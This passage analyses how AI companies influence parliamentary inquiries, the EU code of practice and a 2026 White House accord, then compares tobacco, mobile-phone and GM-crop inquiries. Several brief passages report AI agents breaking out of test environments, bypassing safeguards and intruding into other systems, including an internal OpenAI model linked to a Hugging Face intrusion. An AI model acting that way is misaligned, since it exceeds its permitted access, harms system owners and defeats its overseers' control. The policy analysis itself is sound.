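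The first panel had weaknesses too. Kokotajlo and Adler both left OpenAI in 2024, so neither could say from direct experience what its staff knew about the incidents of 2026. Some of the evidence was second-hand. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that one former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. That is worth following up, but a committee can't give one employee's reported opinion the weight of a test result. Former insiders can also have interests of their own. Adler, for instance, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which might well have more work if the law required independent checks.

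The companies sent policy staff, and the programme allotted one hour in total for all four companies. If the committee's eleven members had split the hour equally, each would have had about five and a half minutes for questions.

Anthropic's witness, Liam Booth-Smith, had also worked in government. He was chief of staff to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, when Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023, and de Zoete, now its director, was Sunak's adviser on AI. Booth-Smith sits in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee cannot summon a peer. He attended voluntarily in October, but if the committee ever had to compel someone from Anthropic to attend, it would have to summon one of his colleagues.

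The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that members had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Such disagreement may help a committee, because it gives companies a reason to point out flaws in each other's positions.

One subject for the session was how the companies work with the AI Security Institute. In early September, as Ruberry reported, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing there. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. A company in that position may have to disappoint one government or the other. The committee would need to ask who had made the decision before concluding that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny, and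 the officials on the third panel might have known the answer as well as the companies did.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 10 November, four weeks after the session, and published it on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Most concern issues on which at least one company had already taken a position or acted.

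| Gap | What companies had said or done elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Developers set their own thresholds in voluntary frameworks |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Developers run and interpret many of the tests themselves |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | An internal OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion |
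| No proof of safety before release | OpenAI's Sam Altman opposed mandatory government approval |
| No mandatory incident reporting | OpenAI told the Australian committee it would support this |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Anthropic objected in 2024 to enforcement before any harm |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Developers that keep their models closed would gain from limits on open ones |
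| Inadequate liability and redress | OpenAI was contesting a lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which protects them |

The committee wanted the incident reporting that OpenAI had said it would accept, but its position on approval before release went well beyond what Altman has been willing to support. It also rejected the idea that developers should decide what risk is acceptable, concluding that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament.

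The committee listed access, verification and safety evidence as separate gaps, and a law could fill one without filling the others. Access would let the institute run its own tests. Verification means checking what a company says about its tests. A duty to supply safety evidence would require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Even with full access, the institute can only advise, so a company that disagrees with its findings can release the model anyway.

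The committee was already considering much of this before it heard evidence on 13 October. UK Parliament published the committee's invitations on 22 September with a list of questions it might ask, including whether safety testing before release should be mandatory, whether firms accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and which international requirements should bind everyone. Two months later the committee made recommendations on the first two, and it published a call for evidence on a global AI safety convention alongside its report. The companies do not seem to have persuaded it to drop anything important on that list.

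The committee's report takes its estimate of AI's benefits from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, rather than from a company. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. The committee converts this into "up to £38 billion" of extra output each year. A company would probably have chosen that figure too, since it is the top of the range. The bottom would be about £12 billion.

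The report's discussion of the risks draws partly on the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. It also cites the inquiry's own hearings for its claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks. The footnote refers to answers given between questions 6 and 23. Questions are numbered in order, so these answers probably came from the former employees, who spoke first on the inquiry's first day.

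The companies also shaped the report through their own disclosures. The committee wrote that recent incidents had damaged trust, with agents breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards. Many of those facts were public only because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed them, though outside researchers and victims supplied others. The companies' disclosures may well have shaped the ten gaps more than the four policy executives' hour of testimony did.

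The Lords committee of 2024 would worry most about the eighth gap, on irreversible release. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, and the Commons committee pointed to Chinese open-weight models that are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. The argument for a strict safeguard is much stronger than it was in 2023, because models can now do more damage. But any safeguard strict enough to address the problem would also protect companies that keep their models closed, which is close to what Lawrence had warned about. It would therefore be sensible for the committee to rely on someone other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google when it decides how strict the safeguard should be.

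The committee plans to keep the inquiry open. It has promised to track companies' commitments, return to unanswered questions and check accounts "against independent evidence and the experience of those affected". Australia's joint committee likewise wants Parliament to set up a permanent committee on AI, which would have some of the leverage over witnesses that a short inquiry lacks.

### Tracing influence from requests to recommendations

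The share of a company's requests that a committee adopts can overstate the company's influence. Suppose a committee adopts six of a company's ten requests, but unions, academics or ministers also asked for five of those six. Only the remaining one is hard to explain without the company, and the committee may have thought of it independently. The best evidence of influence is therefore the adoption of requests that nobody else would make. In Australia, the copyright exemptions came closest to being such a request, since few people without an AI product to train had much reason to want them, and the committee rejected them. Safety obligations had many other supporters, so their adoption is very weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

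A large enough data set would make distinctive requests easier to find. The Humanware Institute's analysis covered 575 contributors, with AI doing the coding and people checking it. Such analysis can help show who asked for what if the coding is accurate enough, but it cannot show why a committee agreed with anyone.

Similar wording also does not reliably show that a committee took a finding from a company. Anthropic told the Australian committee that capabilities were advancing faster than the work needed to keep models under control, and about six weeks later the British committee published almost the same view. The British committee's footnote suggests that it took the view from the companies' critics, and the view was already common by then.

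A company may have influenced a committee even if the committee rejected its request. Companies can ask for more than they expect to get, and a committee that refuses an exemption may still choose a milder payment scheme than it otherwise would have. Influence can also keep a recommendation out of a report altogether, which leaves nothing in the report to compare with the company's submission. There is no published evidence that either happened in these two inquiries, but comparing submissions with final reports would be unlikely to detect it.

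Committees' claims about their own influence call for the same caution. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out principles on AI safety in answer to Byrne's questions. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee's report had contained many of them. That may be right, but Byrne has an interest in saying so. In the same exchange, Burnham also quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before, which warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". The institute could have learned some of this from published work, but it depends on the companies for much of what it knows about unreleased models. The companies' evidence may therefore have reached Burnham through the institute without anyone citing a company.

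Drafts would answer more of these questions than finished reports can. If a committee published each draft and who proposed each change, readers could see whether a sentence had moved closer to a company's position and at whose request. The marked-up Australian letter is that kind of record, and it became public because a senator objected to it.

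## Companies as advisers and co-authors of rules

Legislators can ignore a request in a company's submission. If the company wrote the draft, though, someone has to notice a clause the company wants, propose an alternative and find support for the change. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the European AI Act offered a definition of hiring tools that was narrower than the company's stated principle, but officials received it as one suggestion among many. If the same definition had been in an official draft, it would probably have become law unless somebody objected.

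Omissions are harder still to correct. Authors can write to a committee if a company's submission leaves out copyright, but if a draft leaves out incident reporting, most readers will argue about the clauses it does contain. Drafting is also harder to trace than testimony. Anyone can look up what each executive told the London committee, but a finished code rarely shows who suggested a sentence. An adviser to the drafters has some of the same advantage, because critics can't respond to advice they haven't heard.

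### When it makes sense to hand over the pen

There is still a reasonable argument for letting companies draft rules. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) uses Crawford and Sobel's setting, in which a company wants a weaker response to a risk than the inquiry does, to compare listening to the company with letting it decide. When the responses they want differ by 0.1, the company's testimony is so vague that the inquiry's average squared error is 0.031. If the company decides instead, it has no reason to be vague. It sets the response 0.1 below the true severity, or at zero if the severity is under 0.1, and the inquiry's average squared error falls to about 0.009.

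The inquiry could also set a minimum response that the company must meet. In this example, the best minimum equals the gap.

| Gap between company and inquiry | Error if the company testifies | Error if the company decides freely | Error if it decides above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.075 |

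A biased company can therefore be more useful drafting a rule than giving evidence, as long as the gap between what it wants and what the inquiry wants is not too large. At a gap of 0.40, the inquiry would do better to ignore the company than to let it decide freely, though it can still benefit from the company's knowledge by letting it choose above a set minimum. Companies and governments probably want much the same thing when it comes to describing a test accurately. They are likely to be much further apart on who decides whether a model is released.

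The model is too favorable to drafters in one respect. Its company decides each case knowing the severity, but a real rule will apply to AI models that nobody has built yet, and the company will know more about those than the regulator does.

Three attempts to bring AI companies into the process gave them very different amounts of control. This section includes the London hearing of October 2026 for comparison.

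| | London hearing (2026) | Senate AI Insight Forums (2023) | EU Code of Practice (2024–25) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | The committee | Four senators | The European Commission chose the chairs; others applied | The White House invited the guests |
| Public sessions | Yes | No, but written statements came out | No, but drafts came out | No |
| Opponents present | Yes, on an earlier panel | Yes, in the same room | Yes, except in workshops for model providers | None reported |
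| Who held the pen | The committee | Senators and their staff | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Meta's chief executive, with help |
| Result | Recommendations | A roadmap for Senate committees | A voluntary code backed by a binding law | A voluntary pledge of one page |

### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 people took part. About half of the 22 guests at the first forum were current or former heads of technology companies, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Bill Gates. The others included Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO union federation, Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild of America West, and Deborah Raji, a researcher known for exposing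 bias in facial recognition.

The organisers kept reporters and the public out. Any senator could attend the first forum but had to submit questions in writing instead of asking the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked. Josh Hawley stayed away and called the event a giant cocktail party for big tech.

Schumer's defence was that senators had to learn quickly and that people speak more frankly without cameras. Ordinary committee hearings continued in public at the same time, and Altman had already testified at one in May. The point about frankness has some theoretical support, because an audience of investors and customers can make a company less candid. But frankness helps most when the listener can ask follow-up questions, and the senators couldn't do that directly. Schumer reported afterwards that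 every guest had raised a hand when asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, though Warren and Zuckerberg could both agree with that and still want opposite laws.

The four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. Their most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research by 2026. On privacy, deepfakes in elections, transparency and testing, they mostly encouraged committees to consider or develop legislation. They didn't propose the licensing agency that Altman had recommended to senators a year earlier. AI Now and a dozen other groups responded with a "shadow report", complaining that the senators had listened to civil society but directed the money to industry's priorities.

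The $32 billion figure predated the forums. It came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body that reported in 2021 and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who also invested in AI companies. Because Schmidt led the commission but was only one of 22 guests at the first forum, the commission is probably at least as important as the forums for assessing industry influence on the roadmap. His role doesn't make the figure wrong, since universities wanted the money too.

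Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by the end of 2025, so what the companies gained from the forums was mostly the absence of binding rules. The companies may have had little to do with that. Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law, though people had been asking for one long before the forums.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Article 56 lets the European Commission's AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other businesses "may support the process". The Act therefore gave providers a stronger formal role than these other groups before drafting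 began.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups and write the text. They were mostly academics and policy researchers, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took written comments on each.

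Providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that other participants had far less contact with the drafters, and could often do little more in the large online meetings than vote for the questions they wanted answered. The Commission's position was that providers were the ones who would have to carry out the code. That is a good reason to ask them whether a measure is feasible, but a weaker reason to ask them, without critics present, which risks the code should cover, because other people know about those risks too.

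The drafts changed most visibly on that second question. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models would have to assess. By the third, discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list of risks for providers to consider. The compulsory list now had four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission that narrowing the law through a code was "dangerous" and "undemocratic".

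The final text, published on 10 July 2025, partly answered them. It kept the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to follow a structured process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights. It requires outside evaluators for the most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Copyright holders did worse, as the final version dropped the third draft's duty to find out about datasets obtained from others. A group of rights holders had already said in March that having no code would be better than adopting the third draft.

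Companies had complained throughout that the drafts went beyond the act, so the changes on discrimination and copyright suited them. The chairs may also have had their own reasons, since a test for biological-weapons knowledge is easier to specify than one for discrimination across a continent, and a code that nobody signed would have protected no one. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the published drafts show when each change was made but not what was said in the providers' workshops just before it.

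### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives, six of whom signed an AI industry pledge with him that one of them, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. House Democrats had asked Johnson in August to call the chief executives to testify under oath.

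Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. By their account, Meta didn't write the accord alone, but nobody has published the drafts.

Huang, Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk of xAI signed. The title on the page is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the wording. Each company training and deploying frontier models should have

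1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

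The clause on hacking plainly responds to that summer's incidents. The board committee might be the most useful part. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that hears directly from the safety team gives such warnings another way to reach the board.

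The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A monitoring system designed to catch one intrusion in ten would pass if it caught one in ten. The reports go to the board, and none of the four measures requires a company to publish them, tell a government or warn a victim. A company could carry out all four and still send its next warning a month late to a public tip-off inbox. A week after the signing, OpenAI's witness in Sydney accepted mandatory incident reporting, which the executives' document left out.

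Enforcement of the accord depends on the companies' goodwill and fear of embarrassment. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also said of the companies, "they're going to be policing each other". As rivals, the companies have a motive to expose each other's failures, but the accord gives them no right to inspect each other. The FTC might also bring a deception case against a company that falsely advertised its compliance.

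Trump also talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over the arrangement and of naming an overseer after consulting the industry, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 3 December the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the signatories and agreed the first dates, which are listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

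| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The order is odd because a board committee that meets by 31 January may be reviewing compliance with standards that the company finished the same day, with the help of an auditor who arrived four weeks earlier. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board meeting is also the only item that the companies merely "aim" to achieve, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

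The signatories described the accord differently. Basu contrasts Amodei, who told reporters it was only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Outside the industry, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the intention balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI open.

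The most specific criticism came from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that had designed its controls, or agree a scope that left out the worst risks. Schellman would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but Desai's point is correct, and readers can check it against the accord's one-page text.

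### Precision, speed and willingness to sign

Defenders of co-drafting usually say that companies make rules more precise, speed up the work, and obey rules they helped to write.

The record suggests that rules are more precise when companies comment on them than when companies write them. Independent chairs wrote the European code, with companies telling them what wouldn't work, and it sets out in detail how to assess a risk, when to bring in outsiders and what to report. The accord, which a chief executive drafted, doesn't define an auditor. Zuckerberg could surely have found someone at Meta who knew, but the pledge was meant to win six signatures over lunch, which gave its drafter good reason to keep it vague.

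The accord took about a week from the state dinner to the signing, whereas the European code took more than nine months and missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. The accord's speed advantage is smaller than this suggests, because it had no dates at all until December. Still, speed is valuable when agents are breaking into government websites. A government could use a quick pledge to cover the months in which it writes something better, but it might instead treat the pledge as a reason not to write it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

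Signatures are easier to count. Most of the main developers had decided about the European code by August 2025.

| Company | European code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | At the lunch, did not sign |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Drafted it and signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | At the lunch, did not sign |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
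| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Signed |

Meta is a difficult case for the argument in favour of co-drafting. It was among the companies with access to the European workshops, but it refused to sign the resulting code, saying that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later, it signed a text with no penalties, of which it was the main author. That signature is weak evidence for co-drafting, because a company will readily sign a promise that it has set at a level it likes. Better evidence is that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all signed the European code, which was far more demanding and which they hadn't controlled. The AI Act probably helped, because a company that didn't sign the code still had to meet the act's requirements.

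It is harder to explain what deterred Microsoft and Amazon from the accord. Both had accepted the more demanding European text, so the accord's burden was probably not the reason.

The best measurements of whether companies do what they signed come from an older White House pledge. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments that they had worked out with the Biden administration, and nine more joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could grade only what the companies chose to publish, so the scores on protecting weights may well be too harsh, since a company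 may have good security that it sensibly doesn't describe. Still, an overall average of 53 per cent is poor for promises the companies helped write.

The European code should eventually provide a stricter test, because the AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. The accord's first test is its deadline of 31 December 2026. The companies could meet it by announcing that they have hired an auditor, but outsiders will learn much more if the companies also name the auditor, publish the scope of the work and disclose what else they pay that firm for.

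## Industry evidence in past inquiries into technologies and products

In Britain's first voluntary agreement with the tobacco industry, in 1972, cigarette makers agreed to print "health hints" on their packs, including advice to leave a long stub. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, write that the companies regularly breached such agreements, and that health warnings did not become compulsory until 1991. An internal planning document from 1989 shows that the companies knew the agreements were ineffective. The companies still promoted them to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

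Outsiders can compare what the tobacco industry knew with what it told investigators because the industry's files eventually became public. Most AI companies' files are still private, so older cases offer a better chance to make this comparison.

### Tobacco executives under oath

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Three weeks earlier David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had told the same subcommittee that nicotine was addictive. If Congress agreed, the FDA would have a much better case for regulating cigarettes as drugs.

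Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* reproduces the transcript. William Campbell of Philip Morris testified that his company did not add nicotine to its cigarettes, that manufacturing removed some of it, and that nicotine was there because it occurred naturally and contributed to the taste. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, later asked each executive in turn whether nicotine was addictive. Six said they believed it was not. The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said cigarettes did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" because they did not intoxicate, and Wyden took that as a no. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard also stood by his earlier testimony that he did not believe smoking caused cancer.

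One of the six was Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson. In 1963 the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug", according to FAMRI's *Brion Trial*, an archive of court testimony. The US surgeon general's committee on smoking could have used this information in the report it was then preparing, which was published in 1964 and did not conclude that nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department later alleged that Brown & Williamson had decided in 1963 to withhold what it knew from the surgeon general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999). The committee was unlikely to notice the omission because it did not know what research the company had done.

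The 1994 hearing did not reveal the Yeaman memo either. The following month, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (University of California Press), an anonymous source known as "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages, mostly about Brown & Williamson, to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) combined papers from an anonymous source with others from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. From 1962 to 1984, staff at the two companies consistently regarded nicotine's effect on the body as the reason people used tobacco. The documents contain little sign of research on nicotine's taste or flavour, which makes Campbell's explanation look weak, though he ran a different company.

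The hearing still did some good, because members pressured the executives into agreeing to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memoranda. When Johnston refused to provide material he considered a trade secret, he was threatened with a subpoena, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

A five-year criminal investigation of the tobacco industry ended in 1999 with only one conviction, of a small Californian company for a misdemeanour. Wyden's question may have made a perjury case harder, because he asked whether the executives believed nicotine was addictive, and "addictive" has more than one definition. If he had requested every study their companies had run on nicotine, the executives would have found it harder to answer with an opinion.

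The government brought a civil case instead. In 2006 the judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that the government had not proved its charge that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* reports that her order required them to keep publishing, for 15 years, internal documents from American health lawsuits. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that litigation has put more than 47 million pages into public archives, but that the record is still incomplete because companies destroyed documents.

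### What Article 5.3 restricts and permits

The documents also influenced a treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 obliges countries that have joined the treaty to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, as far as their own law allows. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) sets out how governments should apply the article, though countries have more freedom to depart from this advice than from the article itself.

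| Kind of contact | What the guidelines recommend for tobacco | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to a regulator or legislature | Permit it where strictly necessary for regulation, and in public if possible | OpenAI's testimony in Sydney |
| Information about the business | Require regular reports on revenue, marketing, lobbying and political donations, with penalties for false information | No general equivalent |
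| Voluntary code offered in place of law | Refuse it | The White House accord, if it replaces legislation |
| Draft laws or policies | Refuse any that the industry wrote or helped to write | OpenAI's proposed wording for the European AI Act |
| Partnership with government | Refuse it | South Australia's memorandum with OpenAI |
| Membership of a policy body | Exclude anyone whom the industry employs | A developer's employee on a royal commission |

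Article 5.3 allows officials to talk to the tobacco industry, although people sometimes treat it as a ban. A committee that needs an answer from a tobacco executive is following the guidelines' recommendations when it asks for it at a public hearing. The guidelines restrict companies mainly as partners, drafters and advisers. Under them, tobacco companies have more duties to provide information than AI companies have in most countries.

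An industry kept off a panel can still be involved in its work. In 1999 the FDA commissioned the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, to study tobacco products that might be less harmful. The institute barred industry scientists from its 12-member committee but invited companies to submit evidence. In *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) used about 1,000 internal documents to trace how the companies responded. Philip Morris hired a lobbying firm to seek access to the process, and its law firm compiled detailed reports on each committee member. Company lawyers vetted the scientific material that went to the committee. The conflict-of-interest rules did not cover peer reviewers, and one reviewer came from a law firm that represented the tobacco industry.

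The companies were pleased with the report, but Tan and colleagues do not claim that this lobbying changed it. The committee might have reached the same conclusions anyway.

Canada had given the tobacco industry a much larger role. Its expert committees of 1996 and 1998 included several company scientists, and the committees' reports printed the minority's opinions directly beneath the majority's conclusions. Eight years after the US surgeon general concluded that nicotine was addictive, the chair wrote of "major disagreement" on the question. Readers could easily have taken this commercial dispute for a disagreement about the science.

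### Mobile phones and the Stewart report

Britain's inquiry into mobile phones kept companies off the panel, heard their evidence and asked them to help pay for research. The Minister for Public Health wanted independent advice because reports about possible harm conflicted. Sir William Stewart, a former government chief scientific adviser, led a group of 12 that included physicists, doctors, epidemiologists and lay members. Hansard (2001) records that all members declared their interests at the outset and that five of their 15 meetings were open.

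The group heard from phone manufacturers, network operators and their trade federation, as well as Friends of the Earth and families in Northern Ireland who opposed phone masts. The industry had a great deal to lose, since about 25 million phones were already in use in Britain. But it doesn't seem to have had secret knowledge of whether phones were harmful, because they had spread so recently that few people anywhere had studied their effects on health.

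*Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), by the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, concluded that, on balance, the evidence did not suggest a risk to the general population. But it said that radiation below the official limits might have subtle biological effects, and it could not rule out harm. It recommended a limit for public exposure about five times stricter than Britain's. It also advised against children making non-essential calls and asked the industry to stop promoting phones to them. It found that hands-free phones distracted drivers about as much as hand-held ones, so companies could not solve that problem by selling hands-free kits.

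The group accepted some of what the industry told it, including a manufacturers' association's statement that every phone on the British market met existing limits. But it wanted phone packaging to show how much radiation users would absorb, as measured by a standard test, and independent inspectors to audit phone masts at random. These measures would let other people check the industry's statements.

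The industry had funded a good deal of research internationally, while publicly funded work in Britain lagged behind. The group did not want to forgo the companies' money, so it proposed that they and the public sector share the cost of a new programme, possibly equally, under a "demonstrably independent panel". The programme began in 2001 with £7.36 million, half from industry and half from the public sector, according to the MTHR Programme. A committee of scientists set the research priorities, chose the projects and monitored them, so that no funder could influence the results.

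The MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013) records that the programme spent about £13.6 million in total on 31 projects and produced nearly 60 peer-reviewed papers. One project compared almost 1,400 young children who had cancer with other children and found no link to phone masts near the mother's home during pregnancy. Another compared just over 800 people who had leukaemia with about 600 who did not, and found no association with regular phone use. It found a hint of extra risk for one type of leukaemia after more than 15 years of use, but this was not statistically significant, and the committee thought it unlikely to be real.

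These results suited the phone companies, and would have been much less convincing if the companies had chosen the researchers. But the arrangement did not remove every conflict of interest. Anthony Swerdlow, who led the leukaemia study, had sat on the Stewart group that recommended the programme, and three members of that group chaired the funding committee in turn. Such overlap is common in a small field and had no obvious commercial effect, but the programme was therefore more independent of the industry than of the people who had proposed it.

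AI developers could pay into a similar fund. However, the phone researchers could buy a handset or measure a mast without a manufacturer's permission, whereas researchers would need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. The programme also took 11 years, and a study of one generation of AI models that took as long would finish after people had stopped using them.

### Genetically modified crops

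In 2003 the British government was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It commissioned a GM Science Review alongside a public debate and a study of costs and benefits. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the review's panel of about two dozen people. Most were academics or worked for public research institutes, but the panel also included critics of GM crops, conservation specialists, and scientists from Monsanto and Syngenta, which both sold GM seed.

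This arrangement gave the companies a part in interpreting evidence as well as supplying it. Carlo Leifert, a specialist in organic farming at Newcastle University, resigned from the panel shortly before its first report came out in July. Press reports said he was worried that supporters of GM crops dominated the panel, and that it had given the Monsanto scientist a leading part in drafting material on food safety. Leifert was not neutral, since his field competed with GM farming, but readers could check his complaint against the list of members.

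Another member, Andrew Stirling of Sussex University, told his colleagues that a prominent scientist from outside the panel had tried to damage his standing with a potential funder of his research. Stirling did not publicly name the scientist, and no published evidence connects a company with the incident. But the complaint shows how someone can put pressure on a panel indirectly, because an academic who fears losing a grant may stop raising objections.

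The review found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops, but did not give them blanket approval. It judged that those already on sale posed a very low risk to human health and recommended assessing each crop separately. It gave more weight to the risk that herbicides used with some of the crops would kill the weeds on which farmland wildlife depends.

The best evidence on how GM crops affected wildlife came from government-funded field trials. The industry supplied seed and helped to find farms, but publicly employed researchers counted the wildlife, and an independent committee supervised them. Half of each field was sown with a GM crop and half with a conventional variety, in roughly 60 to 70 fields for each crop. In October 2003 the researchers reported that GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better.

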